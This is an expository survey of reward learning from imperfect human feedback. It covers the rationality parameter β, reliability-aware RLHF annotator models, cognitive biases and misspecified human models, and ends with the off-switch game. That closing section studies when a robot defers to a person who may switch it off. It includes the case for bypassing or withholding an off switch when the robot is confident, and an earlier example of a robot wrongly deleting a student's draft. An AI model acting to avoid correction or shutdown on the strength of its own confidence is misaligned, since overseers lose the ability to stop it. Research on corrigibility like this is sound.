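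In 2022, Ghosal and colleagues tested how much a wrong β affects reward learning, using simulated 10 × 10 grids of coloured tiles. The unknown reward function gives each of four colours a value, and the robot chooses between 1,000 candidate functions. A simulated person provides demonstrations, comparisons or stops. For a stop, the person sees the robot's planned path and picks the point where it should halt. The robot first fits β using 5 queries for each of 4 randomly chosen calibration rewards, then uses 5 new queries to learn the unknown reward.

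Ghosal and colleagues compared a robot that fitted β with one that always assumed β = 1 and one that was given the true β. The fitted values were close to the true ones, with a mean error of 0.05 to 0.06 depending on the kind of feedback. When the person's choices were very noisy, the robot that assumed β = 1 had much higher regret, while the robot that fitted β did almost as well as the one that was given it. When the person was more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 increased regret only a little. It made the estimated values of the colours less accurate, but a robot can choose good routes even when those estimates are wrong.

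Ghosal and colleagues give three propositions to explain why overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it.

1. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among those that make their choices most likely, whatever β the robot assumes.
2. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the robot becomes in its conclusions.
3. If the person makes a mistake, the probability that the robot assigns to their choice under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

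The proof of the first proposition omits the denominator of the choice rule, and the claim can fail when the denominator is included. If a person loses 4 points on a wet tile and always takes the detour, a robot that assumes β = 2 will find that these choices fit a loss of 10 points slightly better than a loss of 4. A weaker claim does hold. Under the true reward function, the choice rule makes the best option at least as likely as a random draw would, so a careful person's choices never count heavily against that reward function.

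The third proposition describes the main danger. Suppose that a person does not mind wet tiles but absent-mindedly takes the detour and loses 2 points. Under the true reward, the robot's model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−2β̂), where β̂ is the value of β the robot assumes. This bound is 0.61 for β̂ = 0.25, 0.018 for β̂ = 2 and 0.00005 for β̂ = 5. With β̂ = 5, one lapse is enough to make the robot almost rule out the true reward.

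A robot that overestimates β can become confident in the wrong reward. A careless person who loses 4 points on a wet tile and has a true β of 0.25 still has about a 28% chance of crossing it on most of five trips. If that happens, a robot that assumes β = 2 and considers only losses of 0 and 4 points will be at least 98% sure that the person does not mind the wet tile. A robot that assumes the correct β will also favor that conclusion, but after three crossings and two detours it will be only 62% sure, so it has a reason to keep asking. Ghosal and colleagues recommend underestimating β rather than overestimating it when no good estimate is available, though a value close to zero would stop the robot from learning.

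### When people err in a consistent direction

Fitting β can partly compensate for systematic mistakes. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrations with three biases. A short-sighted person discounts later rewards too heavily, a person with an extremal bias attends mostly to the most intense moments, and an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes. For the first two biases, the robot that fitted β had lower regret than the one that used the default β = 1. When those two biases were combined, regret was 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.37 with the default, on a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than acting at random. A robot given the exact biases reached 0.05.

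Fitting β did not help when the person was optimistic, because an optimist has false beliefs about the dynamics, which no single level of noise can represent. The best β for an optimist varied with the reward function, so a β fitted on the calibration tasks did not transfer to the new task. When the optimism was extreme, the choice rule could not reproduce the person's behaviour well with any candidate reward.

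A good fit to a person's behaviour doesn't guarantee that the robot will learn the reward well either. For an extremely short-sighted person, β was stable across reward functions and the choice rule reproduced their behaviour closely, but the robot still learned less than one that modelled the bias. Almost every candidate reward fitted the behaviour equally well, so the robot could not identify the true one.

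### When comparisons teach more than demonstrations

A demonstration can carry more information than a comparison, because the person chooses from all possible trajectories and not just two. Ghosal and colleagues found that it does so only when β is high. At low β, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration, even though the simulated person was equally reliable at both.

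A smaller example shows why. A floor has 16 tiles, four of them marked. The person likes one of the marked tiles, which is worth 2 points to them, and the other 15 tiles are worth nothing. They can give a demonstration by walking to any tile, or a comparison by saying which of two marked tiles they prefer.

| β | Information gain from a demonstration | Information gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
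| 0.25 | 0.011 bits | 0.022 bits |
| 2 | 1.34 bits | 0.44 bits |

A careful person usually walks straight to whichever of the four marked tiles they like, which reveals their preference. A careless person usually ends up on one of the 12 unmarked tiles, which reveals almost nothing about it. The comparison removes those 12 options by offering only two marked tiles. Half the time the person likes neither of them, but when the person is careless (low β), this loses less information than including the unmarked tiles would.

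Researchers commonly start with demonstrations and refine the result with comparisons, but this may be the wrong order for a person who finds demonstrations difficult. A robot that chooses its own queries uses β twice, first to pick the query and then to interpret the response. In one simulation, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. Assuming β was 1 for all three reduced the robot's performance mainly by making it pick the wrong queries. In another simulation, the robot assumed β was 10 when the true values were between 0.1 and 1, and misinterpreting the responses reduced its performance more than picking the wrong queries did.

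Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people aged 21 to 58. Each person saw five reward functions in turn and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each. The demonstrations were hard on purpose. The controls ran at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding in its last direction if the person did not press a key in time. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and could see how long each trajectory spent on each colour. For each reward function, the robot fitted β using the data from the other four.

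Fitting β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and most clearly when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

With seven participants, the study can give only a first indication. Its 35 trials are not independent, because each person contributed five. Everyone gave all 25 demonstrations before the 25 comparisons, so practice may have improved the comparisons. The study shows that a robot benefits from taking into account that an awkward interface makes people clumsy. But the reward function was on the screen throughout, so the study does not measure how consistently people act on their own wishes.

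### When a less reliable teacher is more informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that always asking the most reliable of several teachers can waste queries. Suppose that a robot wants to learn how people value two restaurants, A and B. A perfect teacher always picks the better one, so the robot learns which is better from one answer but cannot learn how much better from further answers. A less reliable teacher sometimes picks the worse restaurant, and does so more often when the two are close in value, so the robot can estimate the difference from how often the teacher makes mistakes.

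The information gain from one answer depends on what the robot still needs to know:

| What the robot does not know | Teacher with β = 1 | Teacher with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant is better, when the difference is 2 points | 0.47 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Whether A is better by 1 point or by 3 | 0.07 bits | less than 0.001 bits |

Barnett and colleagues have the robot calculate, for each teacher, how inaccurate its belief about the reward would be on average after hearing that teacher's answer. The robot then asks the teacher whose answer would leave the lowest expected error. They measure error either by the squared distance between the believed and true reward parameters or by how little probability the robot assigns to the true parameters. They prove that the belief converges on the true reward as the number of random queries goes to infinity, as long as every teacher's β is positive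 and finite.

In their simulation, the robot learned how much cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food matter in a restaurant. It had 21 teachers, with β spread evenly from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions in each of 100 runs. Choosing the teacher this way gave more accurate results than always asking the most reliable teacher, always asking the teacher with β = 1, or asking one at random. The robot tended to ask reliable teachers at first, to find out which restaurants were better, and then less reliable ones, to find out by how much.

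The advantage depends heavily on knowing each teacher's β, as Barnett and colleagues assume, because a robot that assumes half the true β infers twice the true difference. Mistakes also have to become rarer as the difference grows. If someone presses the wrong button one time in ten regardless of how far apart the options are, their mistakes reveal nothing about the size of the difference, and the robot will conclude that every difference is small. Asking a reliable teacher about more varied pairs is often a safer way to learn how large the difference is. For example, if the teacher prefers A to B even when B comes with a known bonus of 2 points, A must be better by more than 2 points.

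### Deciding when to ask, and whom

Barnett's robot does nothing except ask questions, and every answer is free. A working robot has to decide whether a question is worth the time and money at all. Freedman and colleagues model this decision as a *hidden utility bandit*. It is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options (called arms) with unknown payoffs. The hidden utility bandit consists of:

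- a set of items, each with a utility that the robot cannot see
- a set of arms, each of which produces items with fixed but unknown probabilities
- a set of teachers, each with a known β and a known cost per question
- a rule for drawing the pairs of items that teachers compare
- a discount factor, so that later rewards count for less

At each step, the robot either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives that item's utility, but isn't told how much that was. If it asks a teacher, it incurs that teacher's cost and hears which of two items the teacher prefers. All the teachers share the same utilities and differ only in reliability and cost.

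In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 points to the student, benchmarks 5 and theory 1. One conference offers 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6 points. Another offers 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. The student's ranking of the three kinds of paper is the same in both cases, so here the system needs to know how strongly the student prefers one kind to another.

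Freedman and colleagues' algorithm, Active Teacher Selection, treats the utilities and the arms' probabilities as a hidden state and maintains a belief about both. Before each step, it simulates many possible futures, including the answers it might receive and the arms it would then pull, and takes the action with the best average result. It can therefore accept a loss to ask a question now because the answer will improve many later choices, whereas Barnett and colleagues' method plans only one answer ahead.

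In simulation, Active Teacher Selection earned more discounted reward than algorithms that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps and then committed to one conference. It also learned the utilities more accurately. The tests covered 20 versions of the conference problem, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps for each. When the algorithm could choose only when to ask, and the teacher was picked at random, it usually failed to find the best conference.

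However, the algorithms with a fixed exploration period were at a serious disadvantage because they estimated utilities only from a nearly random teacher. Its β was 0.01, while the other two teachers had β values of 0 and 50. Even when comparing applications with theory, which differ by 7 points, this teacher gives the right answer only 52% of the time. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of planning from the benefit of avoiding this teacher.

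Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated COVID-19 vaccine trial, in which the "teachers" are three kinds of test: a symptom survey that costs $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a laboratory PCR test at $62. Active Teacher Selection identified the most effective vaccine with few tests. An algorithm that randomly assigned people to a vaccine or to no vaccine earned slightly more reward because it paid for no tests, but it did not identify the best vaccine. If identifying the best vaccine matters in its own right, as it does in a trial, the reward has to include the value of doing so.

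### Annotators who train language models

Companies that train language models from human feedback face the same problem with far more teachers. Annotators compare two responses to a prompt, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the language model to score well on it. Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential papers from 2020 and 2022 assumed a single teacher, although annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

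A single β cannot describe a group of annotators whose βs differ. Suppose that half the annotators have β = 0.25 and half have β = 2. On pairs that differ by 2 points, the group picks the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 0.70. On pairs that differ by 20 points, it picks the better response 99.7% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.28. Any single value the developers choose will therefore be wrong for some comparisons. Shirali and colleagues proved in 2025 that, in general, no single Boltzmann model can represent a mixture of different ones.

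Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey methods that give each annotator their own β and choose the comparison and the annotator together. If x is the difference between the two responses' features, and p is the probability that annotator j prefers the first response, then one answer carries the following information about the reward parameters θ:

I = βⱼ² · p(1 − p) · x·xᵀ

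A *D-optimal design* selects the queries that maximise the determinant of the total information matrix, which makes the region of plausible values for θ as small as possible. In the formula, a higher βⱼ increases the first factor but shrinks the second, because it pushes p towards 0 or 1. For a single unknown parameter, the product is largest when βⱼ times the difference in value is about 2.4, so the most informative annotator for a comparison is one who gets it right about 92% of the time. This restates the result of Barnett and colleagues that close comparisons should go to the most reliable annotators and easier ones to less reliable annotators.

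A person's reliability also varies by topic. A programmer might have β = 2 on questions about code and 0.3 on questions about medicine, while a doctor has the reverse. An algorithm that gives each of them one overall β would treat them as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues describe dual active learning, a 2026 method that lets β vary with the type of prompt and uses a D-optimal design to choose the conversation and the annotator jointly. A 2025 method instead predicts β from information about the annotator, such as their background. Both methods depend on the quality of the reward model, because the information formula uses the current estimate of θ. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how accurate this approximation is when the reward model is a deep neural network.

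*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) replaces β with a *confusion matrix* for each annotator, a table of how often they give each answer when the true answer is "first response", "second response" or "tie". The true answers are unknown, so the method infers the probable ones from everyone's votes, giving more weight to annotators who seem accurate. It then recalculates each annotator's table from those answers and repeats both steps. A confusion matrix can represent habits that β cannot, such as calling a tie whenever the choice is difficult.

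The method cannot represent how mistakes depend on the size of a preference. It gives an annotator the same error rate on a close comparison as on an obvious one when the true answer is the same, so it discards the evidence that Barnett and colleagues use. It also fits the votes equally well with every inferred preference and every annotator's table reversed, much like Armstrong and Mindermann's pair (−p, −R), so it has to assume that annotators are right more often than wrong.

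Huang and colleagues then give less weight in training to comparisons on which reliable annotators disagree. The reduction is mild, because the weight never falls below one half. With five equally reliable annotators and the formula's one adjustable parameter, λ, set to a typical value of 0.5, a 3–2 vote receives a weight of 0.53 and a unanimous vote receives 0.98.

All these methods treat disagreement at least partly as error, but annotators may disagree because they want different things. A model with one shared reward can account for a person with unusual values only by assigning them a low reliability, which gives their answers less weight. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could also correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the system would stop asking some groups. They suggest checking the estimates for such patterns and limiting how unevenly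 a system may distribute its questions.

### A separate β for each feature

Reliability can vary within a single answer too. The separate β for each feature in *Robots That Know What to Ask* can also differ from one query to the next. In a simple version of such a model, the probability of preferring route A to route B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ βₖ·θₖ·xₖ))

where xₖ is the difference between the routes in feature k, θₖ is how much the person values that feature, and βₖ is how closely they attend to it.

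On the tiled floor, suppose that the person loses 4 points on a wet tile but looks mainly at route length, with β = 2 for length and β = 0.25 for wetness. The detour's two extra steps contribute −4 to the sum and avoiding the wet tile contributes only +1, so the person chooses the detour just 5% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 2 for both features and starts from even odds will be almost certain, after seeing the person choose the wet route once, that they do not mind wet tiles. Lowering the single β would make the robot less certain of this, but it would also make the robot less certain about how much the person minds extra steps, even though the person judged length carefully.

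A better query would show two routes of equal length, only one of which crosses a wet tile, and point out the tile. If that raises the person's β for wetness to 2, they will choose the dry route more than 99.9% of the time. The robot needs a change in attention like this, or independent evidence about the person's attention, because βₖ and θₖ appear only as a product. As long as attention to a feature stays the same, the robot can't tell from the person's choices whether they overlook the feature or don't care about it.

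## Systematic mistakes and models that fit them badly

Adjusting β changes how many mistakes a robot expects a person to make, but not which ones. Someone who always gives in to the nearest treat, or always underestimates how long a job will take, errs in the same direction every time, so watching them for longer can make the robot more confident in a wrong explanation. Ghosal and colleagues' optimist, for whom no single β worked, is an example. The alternative is to build the bias into the robot's model of the person.

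### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman update, which an ideal planner applies repeatedly to work out how much each state is worth:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′|s,a)·[r(s,a,s′) + γ·V(s′)]

For each action, the planner averages over the states it might lead to, counting both the immediate reward and the discounted value of what comes later. It then keeps the total for the best action. Each application lets the planner look one step further ahead. Chan and colleagues turn this planner into a biased person by changing one part of the update:

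| Part of the update | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| The max | An average that favours better actions, controlled by β | Noisy choice |
| The probabilities T | Likely outcomes seem even likelier, or less so | Wrong idea of how much control one has |
| The probabilities T | Good outcomes seem likelier, or bad ones do | Optimism or pessimism |
| The reward r | Large amounts count for less than their size, and losses are weighted separately from gains | Loss aversion, insensitivity to scale |
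| The sum of r and later value | Partly replaced by whichever is larger | Attention to the most intense moment |
| The discount γ | A smaller γ, or only a few applications of the update | Short-sightedness |

For example, people often overestimate their power over chance events. To model this, Chan and colleagues raise each probability to a power n and rescale, which gives the believed dynamics:

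T̂(s′|s,a) = T(s′|s,a)ⁿ / Σₛ″ T(s″|s,a)ⁿ

If a step on a slippery floor goes where the person intended 70% of the time and slides to one other tile 30% of the time, a person with n = 2 believes it goes as intended 84% of the time. As n grows, they come to believe they never slip.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

Chan and colleagues simulated these people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function well enough to check the robot's answer. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. In three of the states the reward was unknown and could take any of four values, which gave 64 candidate reward functions. The robot saw 3, 15 or 30 of the person's actions and updated its belief by exact Bayesian inference, so approximation error could not affect the results.

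When the robot knew the type and strength of the bias, it often learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. With 30 actions, every bias except the distorted reward made the person more informative at one or more of the strengths tested. Other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the person less informative. Chan and colleagues picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the results, so their findings don't show that a typical bias helps.

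A simulated driving task shows how a bias can help a robot infer a person's reward. A driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, without losing speed. The robot considers four equally likely values for how much the driver cares about speed, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars in all four cases. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead goes off the road to overtake the front car if they care enough about speed, and merges between the cars if they don't.

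The robot gained 1.00 bit from the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.81 bits from the one who planned five and less than 0.01 bits from the one who planned seven. A driver who overtakes in two of the four cases reveals 1 bit, and a driver who acts differently in only one case reveals 0.81 bits. The driver who planned seven steps ahead did the same thing in every case, so the robot learned almost nothing.

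Chan and colleagues also prove that the gap can be as large as the robot's whole uncertainty. Suppose one action is worth θ, which is always positive, and the other is worth zero. A rational person takes the first action whatever θ is, but a Boltzmann-rational person takes it more often the larger θ is, so their complete policy reveals θ exactly. Barnett and colleagues' less reliable teachers were useful for the same reason. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, but did not test this on people.

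### Mistaking a bias for noise

The benefit depends on the robot having the right model. In the same environments, Chan and colleagues tested a robot that treated every biased person as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. It learned so badly that it could have done better by ignoring the person and keeping its prior.

Suppose a biscuit worth 1 point is two steps away, and a cake worth either 0 or 4 points, with equal probability, is on the far side of the floor. The person looks only three steps ahead, so they always take the biscuit. A robot that models this limit correctly learns nothing about the cake's value from the choice. If it assumes instead that the person considered both options with β = 2, it assigns a 99.7% probability to the cake being worthless.

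We can score such a belief by its *log loss*, which is −log₂ of the probability that the robot assigns to the truth. Even odds score 1 bit. The mistaken robot scores almost 0 if the cake is worthless but 8.5 bits if it is worth 4 points, an average of 4.2. If it assumed β = 0.25, its average would be only 1.06 bits. The damage that Chan and colleagues found may therefore come partly from the high β they gave the robot, and not only from the missing bias.

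The robot's model of the person's bias did not have to be exact. In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. A robot also did much better when it expected a short-sighted person to discount the future heavily, but the person actually ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps.

### Learning the bias from data

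Knowing which type of bias a person has is a strong requirement. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a robot that looks for impatience instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

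Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. If the reward is known, the robot can adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour. It can then hold the network fixed and adjust the reward on a new map until the two match again. This assumes that the person plans in the same way on every map. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility theorem, the robot needs a further assumption, and Shah and colleagues tried two:

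- The robot knows the reward for some tasks. It learned the planner from 7,000 policies with known rewards and then inferred 1,000 unknown ones.
- The person is close to optimal. The robot first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 policies with unknown rewards.

The simulated people moved around 14 × 14 grids. Some were overconfident or underconfident about where a move would take them, and others were short-sighted. Two more, based on the work of Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, preferred $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but would take the $100 once it was available immediately. The naive one did not foresee this change of mind, so it headed for a large reward along a route that passed a small one, and stopped at the small one. The sophisticated one foresaw it and took a longer, more dangerous route around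 the small reward. A robot that assumes people choose rationally would take this detour as a sign that the person dislikes the small reward.

Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much of the maximum reward a robot could earn with the reward function it had inferred. Averaging their figures separately for people with and without random noise gives:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
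|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect choice | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns planner from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-perfect choice | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was the safer choice when the robot did not know what kind of person it was watching. But the network was a poor enough substitute for exact calculation that, for every bias without noise, an exact planner with the wrong assumption beat both learned planners. Random noise made the exact planner fail, and that is the one kind of error that β already describes. The comparison does not show how well an exact planner that allowed for noise would have done.

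Without the near-optimal start, joint training recovered only 2.6% of the possible reward, but it was the best at predicting what people would do on maps with the walls moved. For the optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimality. As with Ghosal and colleagues' short-sighted person, the model matched behaviour well without recovering the reward, and here it matched behaviour well even in new surroundings.

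### From behaviour straight to reward

If the robot has examples of behaviour with known rewards, it may not need a model of the planner. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train one neural network to condense a set of trajectories into a short summary of the task, and another to predict the reward of any state from that summary. Training minimises the squared error between predicted and known rewards. The person need not be attempting the task, as long as their behaviour gives some clue to it.

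Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction converges on the average reward given the behaviour. For example, if the behaviour leaves a 70% chance that a wet tile carries a 4-point penalty and a 30% chance that it carries none, the network will predict a penalty of 2.8 points. Planning with this average is the best the robot can do if it has to act immediately, because expected total reward depends only on the average reward of each state. However, the average does not show how uncertain the robot is, so a robot that had only the average could not decide when to ask a question.

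The main tests used a simulated robot arm. In one, the task was to pick up an object and move it, but the demonstrations were only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without picking anything up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for a policy trained on the true rewards. Three standard imitation methods made no progress. The method also worked better with demonstrations that were consistently wrong, such as reaching for the mirror image of the goal, than with very noisy ones. A consistent error can be reversed, so this result agrees with Chan and colleagues' finding.

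A version of the method came close to the maximum score for all twelve kinds of simulated person on the 2019 grid benchmark. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did better than Shah and colleagues' network because it did not have to learn a planner and then work backwards through it. The weak 2019 results may therefore be due more to that network than to the idea of learning biases from data.

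The method needs a lot of data. The gesture experiment used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. In a harder version, where the arm circled the wrong place, cutting this to 80 tasks with 100 known rewards each reduced progress towards the goal from 78% to 2%. All the demonstrators were scripted, and a simulator supplied the rewards. With real people, the method has the same problem as calibrating β on assigned rewards, because its guarantee requires them to behave the same way during training and use.

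### People who are still learning

These methods all treat a person's bias as fixed, but people improve with practice and discover what they like by trying things. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone exploring film genres while a recommendation system records what they choose but not how much they enjoy it.

Suppose first that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average reward they lose per choice shrinks towards zero. The system can do nearly as well as they do by treating their latest choice as the best one, but it cannot learn how much they value anything else. Someone who always watches thrillers might love only thrillers or like every genre equally, and they lose nothing by their choices in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can overcome this limitation.

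The system can learn more if the person is converging on Boltzmann-rational choice and the system knows their β. It counts how often they choose each option and works out the differences in value from the ratios, as economists do from choice probabilities. If they choose thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% of the time, and β = 1, thrillers are worth about 0.69 points more, which is ln(60/30). Early choices distort the frequencies but make up a shrinking share of the total. If the person's accumulated error grows with the square root of the number of choices, a hundred times as many choices make the upper bound on the system's average error roughly ten times smaller. The bound is weak when the person hardly ever chooses some option, because rare choices give little evidence of its value. The results are proved but not tested in experiments, and they don't cover a person whose β also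 changes with practice.

### How accurate the model has to be

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) examine whether a nearly correct model of the person leads to a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the model gives every choice its true probability and grows as its predictions get worse.

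They first prove that when actions are continuous, such as how far to turn a dial, a model of the person can be almost exactly right in every state and for every reward, and still lead the robot to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

To see how, suppose the dial runs from 0 to 1, and that θ near 0 means the person likes low settings while θ near 1 means they like high ones. The robot sees the person choose 0.8 once and infers a high θ. In fact θ is almost 0, but people with such a low θ are a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a tiny window around 0.8, and this choice fell inside it. If the window is a trillionth of the dial wide, only about one in a thousand of their choices falls there, so the model is still nearly correct overall.

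Hong and colleagues regard this as unlikely in practice, since the proof invents a quirk to match whatever data the robot has. Their second theorem rules out such quirks by requiring *strong log-concavity*. If one plots the logarithm of a choice's probability against θ, the curve must have a single peak and bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Roughly, if a person already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Then

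expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, so errors about situations that never arise do no harm. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward.

Hong and colleagues note that even a simple navigation problem can violate this condition. When it does hold, c may still be very small. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, where θ is the difference in value and p is the probability of choosing the first option, the curvature is β²p(1 − p). With β = 2, this is 1 when the person is indifferent but 0.08 when they choose one option 98% of the time. The same c has to hold for every θ that the robot considers, so including extreme values makes the guarantee much weaker.

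Hong and colleagues also derive limits for particular biases. If the person's believed dynamics differ from the robot's model of them, the KL divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in the dynamics) / (1 − γ)²

With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 limits the divergence only to 800. A model that treats the four actions as equally likely has a divergence of at most 1.4, so this guarantee is almost uninformative about long-term planning.

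These results are compatible with Skalse and Abate's 2024 proof that slightly wrong dynamics can produce a very different reward function, because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one true θ. This assumption excludes cases such as the hidden bonuses and penalties for slipping that cancel each other out. Hong and colleagues' theorem therefore describes the effect of a wrong model after the designer has dealt with the ambiguities in the reward.

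In simulations by Hong and colleagues, the error in the inferred reward fell steadily as the robot's model of the person improved. The simulations used grids with a goal of unknown value, and a lunar landing game in which the robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people, then gradually moved the robot's model from near-optimal play towards that policy. The inferred position became more accurate, with no sudden large errors. But the robot had only one number to infer in each task, and its model ended up as an exact copy of the policy that generated the data. A robot learning a household's wishes would have to infer more than one number, and its model of the people would not be exact.

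### Lowering β where a bias is likely

Developers who train language models on human comparisons cannot easily write down a planner for every bias their annotators might have. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler remedy, giving each comparison its own β and lowering it when the chosen answer looks biased. Its example is a well-known puzzle about Linda, a former student activist. Most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

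A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a bias influenced the annotator's choice. The comparison then receives

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k·(τ − D)))

where τ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and τ = 0.5, for example, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. The judge looks at the answer the annotator chose as well as the question, so someone who avoids the trap in a misleading question still counts fully.

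A separate β for each comparison can succeed where a single β fails. Suppose three annotators pick the biased answer for every one who picks the correct answer. With any fixed β above zero, the reward model scores the biased answer higher, because β changes only the size of the inferred difference, not its direction. With separate values, the correct answer scores higher if the β for the correct choices is more than three times the β for the biased ones.

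Horter and colleagues tested this on a dataset that covers 29 biases, with labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. The language model trained with varying β answered correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% without this training and less than 2% with a fixed β. When the labels favoured the biased answer five to one, the model trained with varying β was still correct 53.5% of the time. On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, varying β again did far better than a fixed β, but its advantage over the model without this training was not statistically significant.

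The method's success depends on how accurately the judge detects each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model beat the fixed-β version by over 80 percentage points. For the four on which the judge was close to chance, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find out where the judge's verdicts pointed the wrong way, and reversed them. The biased labels were simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would handle the mixture of biases in real annotators.

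Lowering β also discards evidence that a learner could use if it modelled the bias. If every annotator made the same mistake, a learner with a low β would learn almost nothing from their choices, whereas one using Chan and colleagues' approach could infer the preference behind the mistake.

Both approaches assume that such a preference exists. That is reasonable for the Linda problem, which has one correct answer, but less so when annotators judge whether a response is harmful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people often answer such questions without holding any stable view. In experiments on two sets of human ratings, they found that removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend repeating questions later and in different words to see whether the answers stay the same. This can expose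 answers with no preference behind them, and rewording can reveal some biases, but someone with a strong enough bias will give the same mistaken answer every time.

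## When a robot should follow a person who may be wrong

A robot often has to act before it knows how reliable a person is. It repeats the person's mistakes if it always obeys, but if it always follows its own judgement, nobody can correct it when it has misunderstood what the person wants.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study this choice in a very simple setting. A robot is considering an action that is worth U points to a person. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can:

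- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- propose the action and let the person decide, which yields U if the person allows it and 0 if they switch the robot off

The robot's only goal is to maximise the person's reward, so it places no value on staying switched on. If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's incentive to defer is the expected value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative:

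Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

A person who never makes a mistake allows every action with a positive U and stops every action with a negative one. Deferring is then worth the average of U with all its negative values replaced by zero, which is never less than E[U] or 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains because the person's decision depends on U, so it would gain nothing from letting lightning switch it off at random.

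The gain from deferring also depends on how uncertain the robot is. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 2 points. If the standard deviation is 10, deferring to a perfect judge raises the expected reward from 2 to 5.07. If the standard deviation is 1, the expected reward rises only to 2.01. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by deferring, and deferring lowers its expected reward if the person might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

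For a Boltzmann-rational person and a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², they derive:

Δ = σ²·β·E[π(U)·(1 − π(U))] − |μ|·P(correction)

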